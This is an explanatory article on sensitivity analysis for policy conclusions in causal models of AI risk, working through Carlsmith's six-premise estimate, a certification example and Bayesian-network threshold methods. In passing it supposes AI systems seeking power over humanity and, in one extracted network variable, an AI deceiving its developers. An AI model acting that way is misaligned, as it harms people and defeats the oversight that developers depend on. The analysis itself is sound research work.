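# Sensitivity analysis for finding the breaking points of policy conclusions in causal models of AI risk

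## What does it mean for a policy conclusion about AI to have a breaking point?

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's results change when its inputs change. Engineers and economists have long used it on models of things like flood defences and vaccination programmes, and it can also be applied to the models of catastrophic AI risk that researchers have built over the past decade. It usually produces a range of results. For example, the estimated chance of catastrophe might rise from 5% to 10% if a certain assumption is too low. Analysts looking for a breaking point have a narrower aim, which is to find how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the recommended policy.

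A causal model consists of variables, the causal links between them, and numbers or equations for how strongly each variable depends on its causes. In a model of AI risk, one variable might be whether developers manage to align a system (get it to pursue the goals they intend), another whether they release it, and a third whether a catastrophe follows. Parameters are the numbers that the model takes as given, such as a probability, a cost or a rate. A policy conclusion is a finding from the model that one option is better than another under a stated objective. Two people using the same model and parameters can reach opposite conclusions if one counts only the risk of catastrophe and the other also counts the medicines that would arrive late if the industry slowed down.

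### How researchers came to model AI risk

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents an early example called ASI-PATH. It focuses on artificial superintelligence (AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects) that arises when a "seed" AI designs a better successor, which designs a better one, and so on.

Barrett and Baum took the fault tree from fields such as nuclear safety. To draw one, an analyst puts the accident at the top and works down through the events and conditions that could combine to cause it. The levels are joined by logic gates. An AND gate requires every event below it to happen, while an OR gate requires at least one. ASI-PATH has six conditions near the top, all of which must hold for a catastrophe: superintelligence by this route is possible, someone builds the seed AI, containment fails, human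 attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, the AI does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Barrett and Baum added influence diagrams to represent policies, with some nodes standing for decisions and arrows running from them to the events they affect. One of their five interventions is a review board that would vet risky research projects. The board has a separate arrow to each way of building a seed AI, because it might stop a large dedicated project but have little influence over an AI that emerges from existing networks. Barrett and Baum also noted that one country's board may have no authority over research in another, and that it may never hear of secret projects.

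ASI-PATH contains no numbers. Every variable is either true or false, because Barrett and Baum judged many of the parameters too uncertain to quantify without much more research. The diagram therefore shows which events a review board could influence, but not whether the board would be worth having. Since the model can't yet support a conclusion about the board's worth, that conclusion has no numerical breaking point. In some places Barrett and Baum were unsure even of the logic, so they drew gates labelled "AND/OR?", which they compared to putting a probability distribution on an uncertain parameter. This kind of doubt, about which variables and links belong in the model, is called structural uncertainty.

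Barrett and Baum point out that an influence diagram is a Bayesian network with decisions added. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop, with a table for each variable giving its probabilities for every combination of states of its direct causes. Multiplying the matching entries from the tables gives the probability of any combination of values for all the variables. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on turning written arguments about AI risk into such networks, uses the textbook example of a lawn. Rain falls with probability 0.2. The grass is wet with probability 0.99 if it rains and the sprinkler runs, 0.80 if it only rains, 0.90 if only the sprinkler runs, and 0.01 otherwise. An arrow also runs from rain to the sprinkler, because the weather affects whether anybody waters the lawn.

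That last arrow is the reason for treating a policy as an intervention. Suppose the gardener never waters in the rain. A neighbour who sees the sprinkler running can conclude that the day is dry, but if she turns it on herself, she learns nothing about the weather. The chance of rain is still 0.2, so the chance of wet grass is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.90, or about 0.92. The standard notation for this second case is do(sprinkler = on). The analyst cuts the arrows leading into the sprinkler, fixes its state and recalculates everything downstream. To find a law's effect in a model of AI risk, the analyst does the same with the law set to "in force" and then to "not in force", and takes the difference between the results. Comparing countries that have the law with countries that don't would mix its effect with whatever led some of them to pass it.

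The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) tried to cover far more than ASI-PATH. It built on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of some of the crucial disagreements, or cruxes, in the debate over AI risk. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a map that starts with analogies and prior beliefs about AI, moves on to how high-level machine intelligence might arrive and how quickly it might improve, and ends with how people might lose control of it. The map also covers whether machine learning will produce systems that are themselves optimisers, and whether safety research would help. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the introduction to a series of posts about the work, describes the plan to convert the map into software that accepts probability estimates and might support decisions, though a fuller numerical model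 came only later. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, the project adopted a much shorter argument that already had numbers for the "inside view" in its software demonstration.

### Carlsmith's six premises

That argument comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the case for concern into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He focused on what he called APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they have a reasonably accurate picture of how gaining power over people would help those plans.

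| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 0.65 | 0.650 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.520 |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.208 |
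| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.135 |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The product is about 5.1%. This is a simple Bayesian network in which each premise depends on those before it, and the two entries of 0.40, for premises 3 and 5, lower the total the most. On premise 3, Carlsmith thought it would be very difficult to build a system that never seeks power on any input, but he was much less sure how difficult it would be to build one that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet. On premise 5, he argued that a trillion dollars of damage, which he put at roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from the end of human control.

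He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". With low-end and high-end values for the premises, the product ran from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also noted that long chains of premises may bias the answer downwards, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so each added premise tends to lower the product. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he conceded that he was already used to thinking in terms of six. Catastrophes of this kind could also happen without all six premises being true, which makes the product a lower bound.

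In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he did not give six new probabilities. In November 2025, when he was about to join the AI company Anthropic, he wrote that he was "substantially more worried" about misalignment than what he took to be the median view there. The 5.1% is a convenient input for an illustration, but it is not a current estimate of the risk. It dates from more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and Carlsmith has since abandoned it.

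Carlsmith's estimate is also not a policy conclusion. He expressly set aside the question of which interventions could lower the risk, and a probability of catastrophe, whether 5% or 50%, can't justify a policy without a claim about how that policy would change it.

### The certification example

Suppose a government is considering a rule requiring developers to get a safety certificate before they build the most capable AI systems. The rule makes certified development safer, but it also drives some development to countries or companies outside its reach, where standards are lower. We will call this constructed example the certification example. Only its first number comes from the literature, and we chose the other four to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

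| Symbol | Meaning | Base value |
|---|---|---|
| P | Baseline risk: probability of catastrophe without the rule | 0.0514 |
| e | Effectiveness: fraction by which the rule cuts the risk of development that stays under it | 0.5 |
| s | Displaced share: share of development that moves out of the rule's reach | 0.1 |
| m | Risk multiple: risk of displaced development as a multiple of the baseline | 2 |
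| c | Cost of the rule, measured in probability of catastrophe | 0.01 |

The cost c covers the money and staff that certification takes and the delays it causes to useful products. To compare these losses with a change in risk, the analyst expresses both as a probability of catastrophe. A value of 0.01 means that the government would accept one extra percentage point of risk to avoid these losses.

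Without the rule the risk is P. With it, a share 1 − s of development stays and carries a risk of (1 − e)P, while the share s moves and carries a risk of mP. Weighting each by its share gives the total:

risk with the rule = P[(1 − s)(1 − e) + sm]

Subtract this from P and collect the terms, and the reduction in risk comes to P[e − s(m − 1 + e)]. The net benefit N of the policy, which is the value of adopting it minus the value of not adopting it, is that reduction less the cost:

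N = P[e − s(m − 1 + e)] − c

If no developer moved, the rule would cut the risk by the full fraction e. Development that does move loses the protection e it would have had at home and takes on extra risk of m − 1. With the base values, the rule would reduce risk by 0.0257 if every developer stayed. Displacement offsets 0.0077 of that, which leaves a reduction of 0.0180. Subtracting the cost of 0.01 leaves a net benefit of about 0.008, so on these numbers the government should adopt the rule.

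Among other simplifications, the formula treats risk as proportional to the amount of development, which would be wrong if a single reckless project were enough to cause the catastrophe. It also lets e and s vary independently, although a stricter rule would probably drive more developers away. Still, the displaced share quantifies the problem Barrett and Baum saw with a review board in one country, and that problem is enough to reverse the sign of the policy's effect.

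### Where the conclusion reverses

A breaking point is the value of a parameter at which the policy conclusion reverses, with the other parameters held fixed. In the certification example, the conclusion reverses where N crosses zero.

Take first the case where certification costs nothing, so that c = 0. What remains is P multiplied by a bracket, and since P is positive, the sign of N is the sign of the bracket. The rule lowers risk only if

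s < e/(m − 1 + e)

which with the base values is 0.5/1.5, or one third. P has dropped out. The table below gives the reduction in risk for three displaced shares. Its columns use Carlsmith's product and the two ends of his sensitivity test.

| Displaced share s | P = 0.01 | P = 0.0514 | P = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0035 | 0.0180 | 0.140 |
| 0.3 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | −0.0010 | −0.0051 | −0.040 |

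Along each row, the numbers grow fortyfold and never change sign. A pessimist who puts the baseline risk, P, at 40% and an optimist who puts it at 1% should both favor the free rule if 10% of development would leave, and both oppose it if 40% would. Two people who agree about P will be on opposite sides if one expects 30% of development to leave and the other expects 40%. Arguments about AI policy often turn into arguments about the probability of catastrophe, but in this version of the model that probability affects how much is at stake, not which option is better. In analysts' terms, P has high output sensitivity, meaning that the model's estimate moves a lot when P does, but no decision sensitivity, because no plausible change in P changes which option is best.

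That result depends on the rule having no cost. If the rule costs 0.01 and the displaced share stays at 0.1, P matters again, because it determines whether the reduction in risk is large enough to outweigh that cost. At P = 0.01 the net benefit is −0.0065, and the government should reject the rule. At P = 0.40 the net benefit is 0.13. The breaking point for P lies between 0.01 and 0.0514 and can be found with simple algebra. Whether the probability of catastrophe can change the decision therefore depends on the form of the model, and in particular on whether some cost stays the same while the risk grows.

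A breaking point also depends on the values of the other parameters. The breaking point of one third assumes a risk multiple of 2. If displaced developers are three times as dangerous as the baseline, the free rule starts to do harm once a fifth of development has left. If they are no more dangerous than before (m = 1), the breaking point is 1, so the rule lowers risk unless everybody leaves. Some parameters have no breaking point within their possible range. For example, with a displaced share of 0.4 and the other base values, no level of baseline risk makes the rule worthwhile, even when it is free.

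The one third shows how far s would have to move from its assumed value of 0.1 before the conclusion fails. It does not measure how likely the conclusion is to be wrong. Judging whether s could plausibly move that far requires evidence about developers and how they respond to regulation, which the formula does not contain.

Other fields have different names for a breaking point. Decision analysts usually call it a threshold. Economists appraising public projects use "switching value" for the value of an input at which a project stops being worth its cost. Econometricians use "breakdown point" for the smallest departure from an assumption at which a finding no longer holds. In statistics, the same term can also mean the share of corrupted data that an estimator can tolerate.

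A tipping point differs from a breaking point because it marks a change in the world that the model describes, rather than in the recommended policy. AI systems now help with the research that makes the next AI systems better, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong that feedback must be for progress to keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. The threshold is a total feedback elasticity of 1, which means that a 1% rise in the efficiency of algorithms raises the pace of further improvement by 1%. Growth dies out below this threshold and accelerates above it, at least until some bottleneck weakens the feedback. Using rough inputs, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the threshold is reached when one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite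 score of AI ability, adds 15% to research productivity. They put the recent figure at about 9% and expect it to be rising, though even the 9% assumes a reported fourfold boost to engineers that they think is very likely an overestimate. Two of them called the calibration "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026), a group that measures AI capabilities. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a closely related threshold between stable and unstable growth. Neither threshold is a breaking point, because neither model compares one policy with another. In the certification example, the recommendation flips when the displaced share passes one third, even though the risk with the rule only rises smoothly from slightly below the risk without it to slightly above. A policy model could include the feedback in AI research as a parameter, and learning that the world had crossed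 the tipping point might or might not change a government's best option.

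## How is the breaking point of one assumption calculated?

Decision analysts find the breaking point of a single parameter by one-way threshold analysis, which has five steps:

1. Fix the options and the objective. In the certification example, the government either adopts the rule or does nothing, and it wants the lowest total of risk and cost.
2. Pick one parameter, x, and hold all the others at their base values.
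3. Express the net benefit N as a function of x, either with a formula or by running the model with and without the policy at several values of x.
4. Solve N(x) = 0.
5. Compare the solution with the range of values that x could plausibly take.

The breaking point depends on the options in step 1. If the government would otherwise set up a voluntary scheme, the analyst has to compare the rule with that scheme, which changes every breaking point.

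When N is a straight line in x, step 4 needs only two values of N. Write N(0) for the net benefit at x = 0 and N(1) for the net benefit at x = 1. The line through them is N(x) = N(0) + [N(1) − N(0)]x, and it crosses zero at

x* = N(0)/(N(0) − N(1))

A third run at x = 0.5 is a quick check for whether the output is linear in x. If it is, the third result must be the average of the other two.

### Five breaking points in the certification example

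In this example, alignment difficulty is the probability of Carlsmith's third premise (that safe systems are much harder to build), and its base value is 0.40. The probabilities of his other five premises multiply to 0.1284, so the baseline risk P is 0.1284 times the alignment difficulty.

At an alignment difficulty of 0, there is no risk to reduce, so the certificates the government pays for have no benefit and N(0) = −0.01. At a difficulty of 1, the baseline risk is 0.1284. With the other base values, the rule removes 35% of this risk, or 0.0450, and subtracting the cost leaves N(1) = 0.0350. The formula gives x* = −0.01/(−0.01 − 0.0350), or about 0.22. The check also holds, since the net benefit at 0.5 is 0.0125, halfway between −0.01 and 0.0350.

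The same two runs for each of the other parameters give the rest of this table. The percentages come from the unrounded breaking points.

| Parameter | Base value | Breaking point | Distance from base | Distance as % of base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 0.40 | 0.22 | −0.18 | −44% |
| Effectiveness e | 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.17 | −35% |
| Displaced share s | 0.1 | 0.20 | +0.10 | +104% |
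| Risk multiple m | 2 | 3.6 | +1.6 | +78% |
| Cost c | 0.01 | 0.018 | +0.008 | +80% |

The breaking point for the displaced share is now 0.20, down from one third when the rule had no downside. A rule with a downside has to reduce risk by at least enough to offset it, so it takes less displacement to reach the breaking point.

The percentage changes in the last column depend on how each parameter is defined, so they can't be used to rank the assumptions by safety. The displaced share has to double, from 0.10 to 0.20, to reach its breaking point. The same change, measured as the share of development that stays, is a fall from 0.90 to 0.80, or about 11 percent. Absolute distances can't be used either, because a change of 0.1 in a probability is not comparable to a change of 0.1 in a risk multiple. The procedure therefore ends by comparing each breaking point with a plausible range. An assumption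 is fragile if its breaking point lies inside the range that informed people would defend, however large the percentage change from the base value.

Most of these parameters have no such range because their values are invented, but baseline risk does. Its breaking point is 0.01/0.35, or about 2.9%. In 2021, Carlsmith's own estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, so he would have rejected the rule at the low end of that range and adopted it at the high end. His later estimate of more than 10% is well above the breaking point.

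Sometimes the formula returns a value that the parameter cannot take. For example, when 40% of development is displaced, no level of baseline risk justifies the rule, and the formula gives −0.78 for alignment difficulty. A value above 1 is impossible for a probability but possible for a multiple like m. If N(0) and N(1) are equal, the parameter has no effect on net benefit, and the formula divides by zero.

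### Why so many of these functions are straight lines

Multiplied out, the certification formula is N = Pe − Psm + Ps − Pse − c. Each symbol appears at most once in each term, so the formula is linear in each parameter (multilinear).

In a Bayesian network, the probability of an event, such as a catastrophe, is also a straight-line function of any single entry, x, in the probability tables. The probability of one complete combination of states is a product of one entry from each table, so x appears in it at most once. The probability of the event is the sum of these products over all the combinations in which it happens, so it equals a constant times x plus another constant.

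The lawn from the previous section is a simple example of this. In the version that comes with the thesis software described below, the sprinkler runs on 1% of rainy days and 40% of dry ones. The grass is wet on about 80% of rainy days and 37% of dry ones. If x is the chance of rain, the chance of wet grass is 0.366 + 0.436x.

The line bends when the analyst enters evidence, meaning that she fixes a variable at a state somebody has already observed. Suppose the gardener finds the grass wet and asks whether it rained. The answer is the probability of rain and wet grass together, divided by the probability of wet grass:

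P(rain, given wet grass) = 0.802x/(0.366 + 0.436x)

The numerator and denominator are both linear in x, but their ratio is a curve, so the two-run formula gives the gardener the wrong value for when rain becomes more likely than not. The ratio is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so a straight line would cross one half at x = 0.5, but the true crossing is at x = 0.31. She can correct this by subtracting one half from the ratio in each run and multiplying the result by the probability of the evidence in that run. This gives −0.183 and 0.401, and the formula then gives 0.31.

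The same repair works for a policy comparison as long as the policy doesn't change the probability of the evidence. The evidence might be that an AI system has already passed its safety tests. If the policy does change that probability, the two options have different denominators and N can cross zero twice.

Kathryn Laskey began this work in 1995 with a method for computing the slope of a queried probability at the base value, which is a guide only to small changes. Enrique Castillo and colleagues then proved that the probability is a ratio of two linear functions of any one table entry. They and, independently, Veerle Coupé and Linda van der Gaag used this result to replace thousands of trial runs with about three for each parameter. Kjærulff and van der Gaag (2000), in *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient*, reduced the computation further with a method that regroups the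 network into clusters of variables and obtains the functions for every entry from one inward and two outward passes through the clusters. Chan and Darwiche (2002), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, gave an algorithm that takes a condition the network's answer must meet and finds every change to a single parameter that would enforce it, in about the time of one simple query. *Sensitivity analysis, multilinearity and beyond* (2015) extended the ratio result to any model with a multilinear formula, whether or not it is a Bayesian network.

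Laskey's slopes are still the usual summary of a parameter's importance, but they are a poor substitute for the breaking point. Van der Gaag and Renooij (2001), in *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, tested this on a 42-variable network that two Dutch oncologists had helped to build for staging cancer of the oesophagus. For each of the network's 932 probabilities, they calculated how far it could move, up or down, before a different stage became the most likely one. With one patient's data, a probability of 0.02 had a steep slope, above 2, yet the most likely stage would not change until the probability reached 0.17. With another patient's data, a probability of 0.20 had slopes of only about a third, and the most likely stage changed at 0.10. In a third case, lowering a probability of 0.05 by just 0.002 changed the most likely stage, and perhaps the treatment.

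### Keeping the probabilities consistent

Each column of a probability table in a Bayesian network lists the probabilities of a variable's states for one combination of its causes' states, so it has to sum to 1. If the analyst raises one entry, she has to lower others to compensate. With two states, the second entry is always 1 minus the first. With three or more, she needs a rule, and the standard one keeps the other entries in the same proportions to each other. If she moves an entry from x₀ to x, she multiplies each of the others by (1 − x)/(1 − x₀).

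The analyst's choice of rule can move the breaking point. For example, the net benefit of a regulation may depend on how rival countries respond. They might copy it (probability 0.5, net benefit 0.02), ignore it (probability 0.3, net benefit zero), or recruit the developers it drives out (probability 0.2, net benefit −0.03). The expected net benefit is 0.004, so the government should regulate.

The chance of copying below which the regulation stops being worthwhile depends on how the model reassigns the lost probability. This breaking point is 0.375 under proportional rescaling, 0.42 if all the lost probability goes to recruiting, and 0.30 if it all goes to ignoring. An analyst who believes the chance of copying is 0.4 therefore needs to know which rule the model uses.

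Proportional rescaling is a sensible default when nobody has a view about where the lost probability should go. *Evidence-invariant Sensitivity Bounds* (2004) reports that it keeps the new probability distribution closest to the old one. Recent software such as *You Only Derive Once (YODO)* (2022) also assumes it. But in a model of AI policy, there is often reason to expect the probability to go to one particular state. For example, rivals who decide against copying a strict rule may do so because they want to attract the developers.

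### From probabilities to decisions

In 2003 Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen studied the sensitivity of influence diagrams, which include decisions and a measure of value. In *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (2008), Bhattacharjya and Shachter made the calculations faster by compiling a diagram into a circuit of additions, multiplications and maximums.

When there is no evidence, the expected utility of any fixed strategy (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability) is a straight line in each parameter. If the government has two options, N is the gap between their lines, and the breaking point is where they cross. If it has more, the analyst compares the option that is best at the base value with each of the others. The distance from the base value to each crossing is the difference in expected utility at the base value divided by the difference in slope. The nearest crossing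 in each direction is a breaking point, so a conclusion can have one below the base value and another above it.

Bhattacharjya and Shachter illustrate this with a woman who is deciding whether to carry an umbrella and can first buy a weather report. When the chance of sunshine is 0.6, her best strategy is to buy the report and take the umbrella only if it predicts rain. This stays best as long as the chance of sunshine is between 0.44 and 0.84. Outside that interval, she is confident enough about the weather to decide without paying for the report. Similarly, if a government can commission safety tests before ruling on an AI system, the tests are worth their cost only while the government is uncertain enough about the system's safety.

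Finding these limits takes more work when there are several decisions in sequence. Bhattacharjya and Shachter's fast algorithm handles all the parameters at once but gives only bounds on the limits. For the umbrella, it shows that the strategy is best between 0.44 and 0.67 and not best below 0.44 or above 0.89. They suggest using it to identify the parameters that look critical, then finding each breaking point with a slower search.

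In a later paper, *Three new sensitivity analysis methods for influence diagrams*, Bhattacharjya and Shachter name two sources of curvature that a plain Bayesian network lacks. One is choice, because the graph of expected value has a kink where the decision-maker switches to a better option. The other is risk aversion, because a cautious decision-maker's utility does not rise in proportion to the money or lives at stake.

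### When two runs give the wrong answer

The same number can also appear in more than one table. Suppose a regulator requires two safety tests and the model gives each the same probability x of missing a dangerous system. If the misses are independent, the probability that both tests miss is x², so its graph against x is no longer a straight line. *Finding an ε-close Variation of Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2023) deals with networks of this kind, including one for COVID-19 with two antigen tests, where the sensitivity functions contain squares and higher powers.

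Curves also appear when one assumption depends on another. So far, alignment difficulty has affected the certification example only through the baseline risk: harder alignment means more risk, and so more for the rule to reduce. But evidence that alignment is harder than expected should also lower confidence in certificates, because developers will struggle to build a safe system even when they are trying to pass. Write d for alignment difficulty and suppose that effectiveness falls in a straight line as d rises, from 0.83 at d = 0 to 0.5 at the base value of 0.40 and to zero at d = 1. With the other base values, the net benefit is

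N(d) = 0.1284 × d × (0.65 − 0.75d) − 0.01

This is positive only between d = 0.14 and d = 0.72. If alignment is easier than that, there is too little risk to justify the certificates. If it is harder, the certificates protect too little to make up for the development they drive away.

The two-run formula misses both crossings. N is −0.01 at d = 0 and −0.023 at d = 1, so the formula returns −0.78, and an analyst who trusted it would conclude that the rule is never worthwhile. Checking the midpoint would reveal the error, because a straight line would give about −0.016 at d = 0.5 and the true value is +0.008.

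The quadratic formula solves this example exactly. Larger models, especially simulations that follow developers and governments over many years, often have no such formula, so the analyst has to find the root by trial. The simplest method is bisection. She finds two values at which N has opposite signs, tries the midpoint, and keeps the half in which the sign changes. In the example, N is positive at 0.40 and negative at 1. It is positive at the first midpoint, 0.70, and negative at the next, 0.85, so the root lies between 0.70 and 0.85. Further halving approaches 0.72. Ten halvings shrink the interval about a thousandfold.

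Bisection finds only one crossing, even if there are others. When the expected utilities are straight lines, an option is best over a single unbroken interval of values, so searching outwards from the base value finds both ends. When they are curves, an option may be best over several separate intervals. The analyst should therefore first run the model at a grid of values across the whole plausible range, then bisect between each pair of neighbouring points where N changes sign. This can still miss two crossings that lie between the same pair of points. If the simulation includes random events, the analyst should also reuse the same random draws in every run, because otherwise noise in N can look like a crossing.

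### A network built from Carlsmith's text

The calculations so far need a model with numbers in it, and building one for AI risk takes a lot of expert time. Meyer (2025) tries to automate this step in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, the University of Bayreuth master's thesis that the lawn example comes from. His software, AMTAIR, uses a language model to list the variables in a text and the causal links between them. It then generates a question for each probability the network needs and uses the language model to answer it, from the author's stated numbers where possible and by inference otherwise. From Carlsmith's report, AMTAIR extracted 23 variables and 29 links, and generated more than 100 questions about probabilities.

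Meyer uses the result to discuss requiring a safety certificate before deployment, a policy much like the certification example. In *AMTAIR*, the chapter on the software, he represents the policy as lowering the probability that developers deploy a misaligned system from 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2. He reports that this lowers existential risk from about 5% to about 1.2%, but does not show the calculation.

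If every catastrophe in the model requires somebody to deploy a misaligned system, risk is proportional to the probability of deployment. Lowering that probability from 0.7 to 0.1 would reduce the risk from 5% to 0.7% (5% × 0.1/0.7), and lowering it to 0.2 would reduce the risk to 1.4%. Meyer's 1.2% is within that range and corresponds to a deployment probability of about 0.17. His other estimate, that certification would be 80–90% effective, fits the 1.2% less well, because it would lower the probability to between 0.07 and 0.14 and the risk to between 0.5% and 1%.

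The 0.7 is harder to trace. Meyer attributes it to Carlsmith's original model, but none of Carlsmith's six premises is the probability of deployment given misalignment. The closest is the fourth, at 0.65, which concerns the damage that systems do once deployed. In AMTAIR's extracted network, 0.70 is the overall probability of deployment, whether or not the system is misaligned. It comes from a table of four probabilities, ranging from 0.30 to 0.90, which depend on how strong the incentives are and whether the AI deceives its developers. A certification rule would have to change several of these probabilities, and Meyer does not specify how.

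The extracted network contains a larger error. It puts the probability of human disempowerment at 0.208 and the probability of catastrophe, if disempowerment happens, at 0.95. Multiplying these gives about a 20% probability of catastrophe, but the network also lists it as 5%. In Carlsmith's chain, 0.208 is the product of the first three premises' probabilities, and the figure for disempowerment is 0.054, so the software seems to have assigned 0.208 to the wrong variable. In the certification example, the error would not change the recommendation, because 5% and 20% are both above the breaking point of 2.9%, but it would nearly quadruple the estimated reduction in risk.

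Meyer's certification case has no breaking point of the kind calculated above, because it leaves out both displacement and cost. Without them, any certificate that prevents some unsafe deployment has a positive net benefit, and varying its effectiveness changes only the size of that benefit. Meyer's figures imply a 76% cut in risk. A rule with that effect, and with the cost and risk multiple of the earlier certification example, would stop being worthwhile once about 32% of development had moved away.

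He describes a threshold test elsewhere in the chapter. If a policy works only when alignment difficulty is below 0.3, and experts disagree about whether it is 0.2 or 0.4, he recommends more research before anyone implements the policy. He offers this as an illustration and does not report running the test on the Carlsmith network. His policy works only below its threshold, whereas the rule in the table is worthwhile only if alignment difficulty is above 0.22. His threshold is more like the upper crossing at 0.72, above which alignment is so hard that certificates no longer protect enough.

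## How are breaking points found when several assumptions change together?

Testing assumptions one at a time can miss a breaking point that appears when they change together. Suppose the government in the certification example worries that certificates will be less effective than expected and that more developers will leave. If only effectiveness e changes, falling from 0.5 to 0.4, the net benefit is still positive, at 0.0034. If only the displaced share s changes, rising from 0.1 to 0.18, the net benefit is 0.0018. Neither change reaches its one-way breaking point (0.33 for e and 0.20 for s), but if both happen together, the net benefit is about −0.002 and the government should reject the rule.

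The rule fails here because the two losses together exceed its initial net benefit of 0.0080. The fall in effectiveness reduces the benefit by 0.0046, and the extra displacement reduces it by 0.0062. The interaction between the two parameters offsets 0.0004 of this loss, because developers who leave give up less protection when certificates are weak. One-at-a-time testing misses any failure that occurs only when two assumptions are both moderately wrong, and the more uncertain assumptions a model has, the more failures of this kind there can be.

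### The breaking frontier

The breaking frontier is the set of combinations of several parameters at which the policy conclusion reverses. To find it for the certification example, the analyst sets the net benefit N to zero and solves for one parameter in terms of the others. Setting P[e − s(m − 1 + e)] equal to c, dividing by P and rearranging gives

s = (e − c/P)/(m − 1 + e)

The term c/P is the cost of the rule as a fraction of the baseline risk, about 0.19 with the base values. If certificates remove less than that fraction of the risk, the rule isn't worth its cost even when every developer stays. Above that level, the formula gives the largest displaced share at which the rule is still worth its cost. The table shows this limit for three levels of effectiveness and three baseline risks, with the cost and the risk multiple at their base values.

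| Effectiveness e | P = 0.03 | P = 0.0514 | P = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The middle column contains three points on the frontier for the base values. The one-way breaking point for s, 0.20, is the point on this frontier where e = 0.5. At e = 0.4 the limit is 0.15, so a displaced share of 0.18 was too high. With P as a third parameter, the frontier becomes a surface, and the table's columns are slices through it.

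A frontier can also help design a policy. A stricter rule would probably raise both e and s. If it raised e to 0.8, it would be better than no rule as long as less than 34% of development left. To beat the original rule, which has a net benefit of 0.0080, it would have to keep that share below 25%.

### The nearest failure

The analyst cannot draw the frontier for more than three parameters, but she can still look for the point on it closest to the base values, called the nearest failure. The change from the base values to this point is the smallest joint change that reverses the conclusion. To find the point, she chooses a measure of distance, then searches for the parameter values that minimise the distance from the base values while keeping N at or below zero.

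Which failure is nearest depends heavily on how distance is measured. The table below gives the nearest failure in the certification example under three measures, when only e and s can change. For each measure, the analyst divides each parameter's change by its unit, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root.

| One unit of change | e at nearest failure | s at nearest failure |
|---|---|---|
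| 1 in either parameter | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 100% of the base value | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 in e, 0.2 in s | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The first measure treats a change of 0.1 as equally large for both parameters, and the nearest failure is mostly an increase in displacement, s. The second measure treats the same 0.1 as a doubling of s but only a 20% fall in e, so the nearest failure is mostly a fall in e, the certificate parameter. The third measure would suit a government that has tested its certificates thoroughly but knows little about how developers will respond, and it puts almost all of the change in s. The nearest failure therefore depends on the units used to measure changes, so an analyst needs to report both. The best units are usually the sizes of error that informed people think plausible, for the same reason that a one-way breaking point needs to be reported with a plausible range.

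Structural engineers do a similar search to estimate how likely a bridge is to collapse, scaling each parameter by its standard deviation. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, the nearest combination of parameter values that causes failure is also the most probable one. Independence is doubtful in the certification example. If effectiveness and displacement both depend on strictness, a rule is less likely to combine low effectiveness with high displacement than the separate ranges suggest.

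The slopes of N at the base values give a quick estimate. Raising s by a small amount reduces N about 1.7 times as much as lowering e by the same amount. Under the first measure, N therefore falls fastest when s rises 1.7 times as much as e falls. Following that line until N reaches zero gives e = 0.45 and s = 0.18, very close to the exact answer. In a strongly curved model this shortcut can lead to the wrong part of the frontier, so a careful search starts from many points.

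### How far can every assumption drift?

According to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, the related method of info-gap analysis grew out of work on mechanical reliability and measures how wrong data and models can be while a decision still gives an adequate result. The analyst states a requirement, such as a net benefit of at least zero, and lets every assumption differ from its estimate by up to a fraction h. The policy's robustness is the largest h at which the requirement holds for every combination of values within those limits.

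The certification rule has a robustness of about 26% if only e and s can drift, and about 12% if all five parameters can. No single parameter reverses the conclusion until it has moved by at least 35%. At a 12% drift, baseline risk has fallen to 0.045 and effectiveness to 0.44, while the displaced share has risen to 0.11, the risk multiple to 2.2 and the cost to 0.011.

N changes linearly with each parameter, so its lowest value within the limits must be at a corner, where every parameter is at one end of its range. Five parameters therefore need only 32 checks. For a curved model, the analyst also has to search inside the limits.

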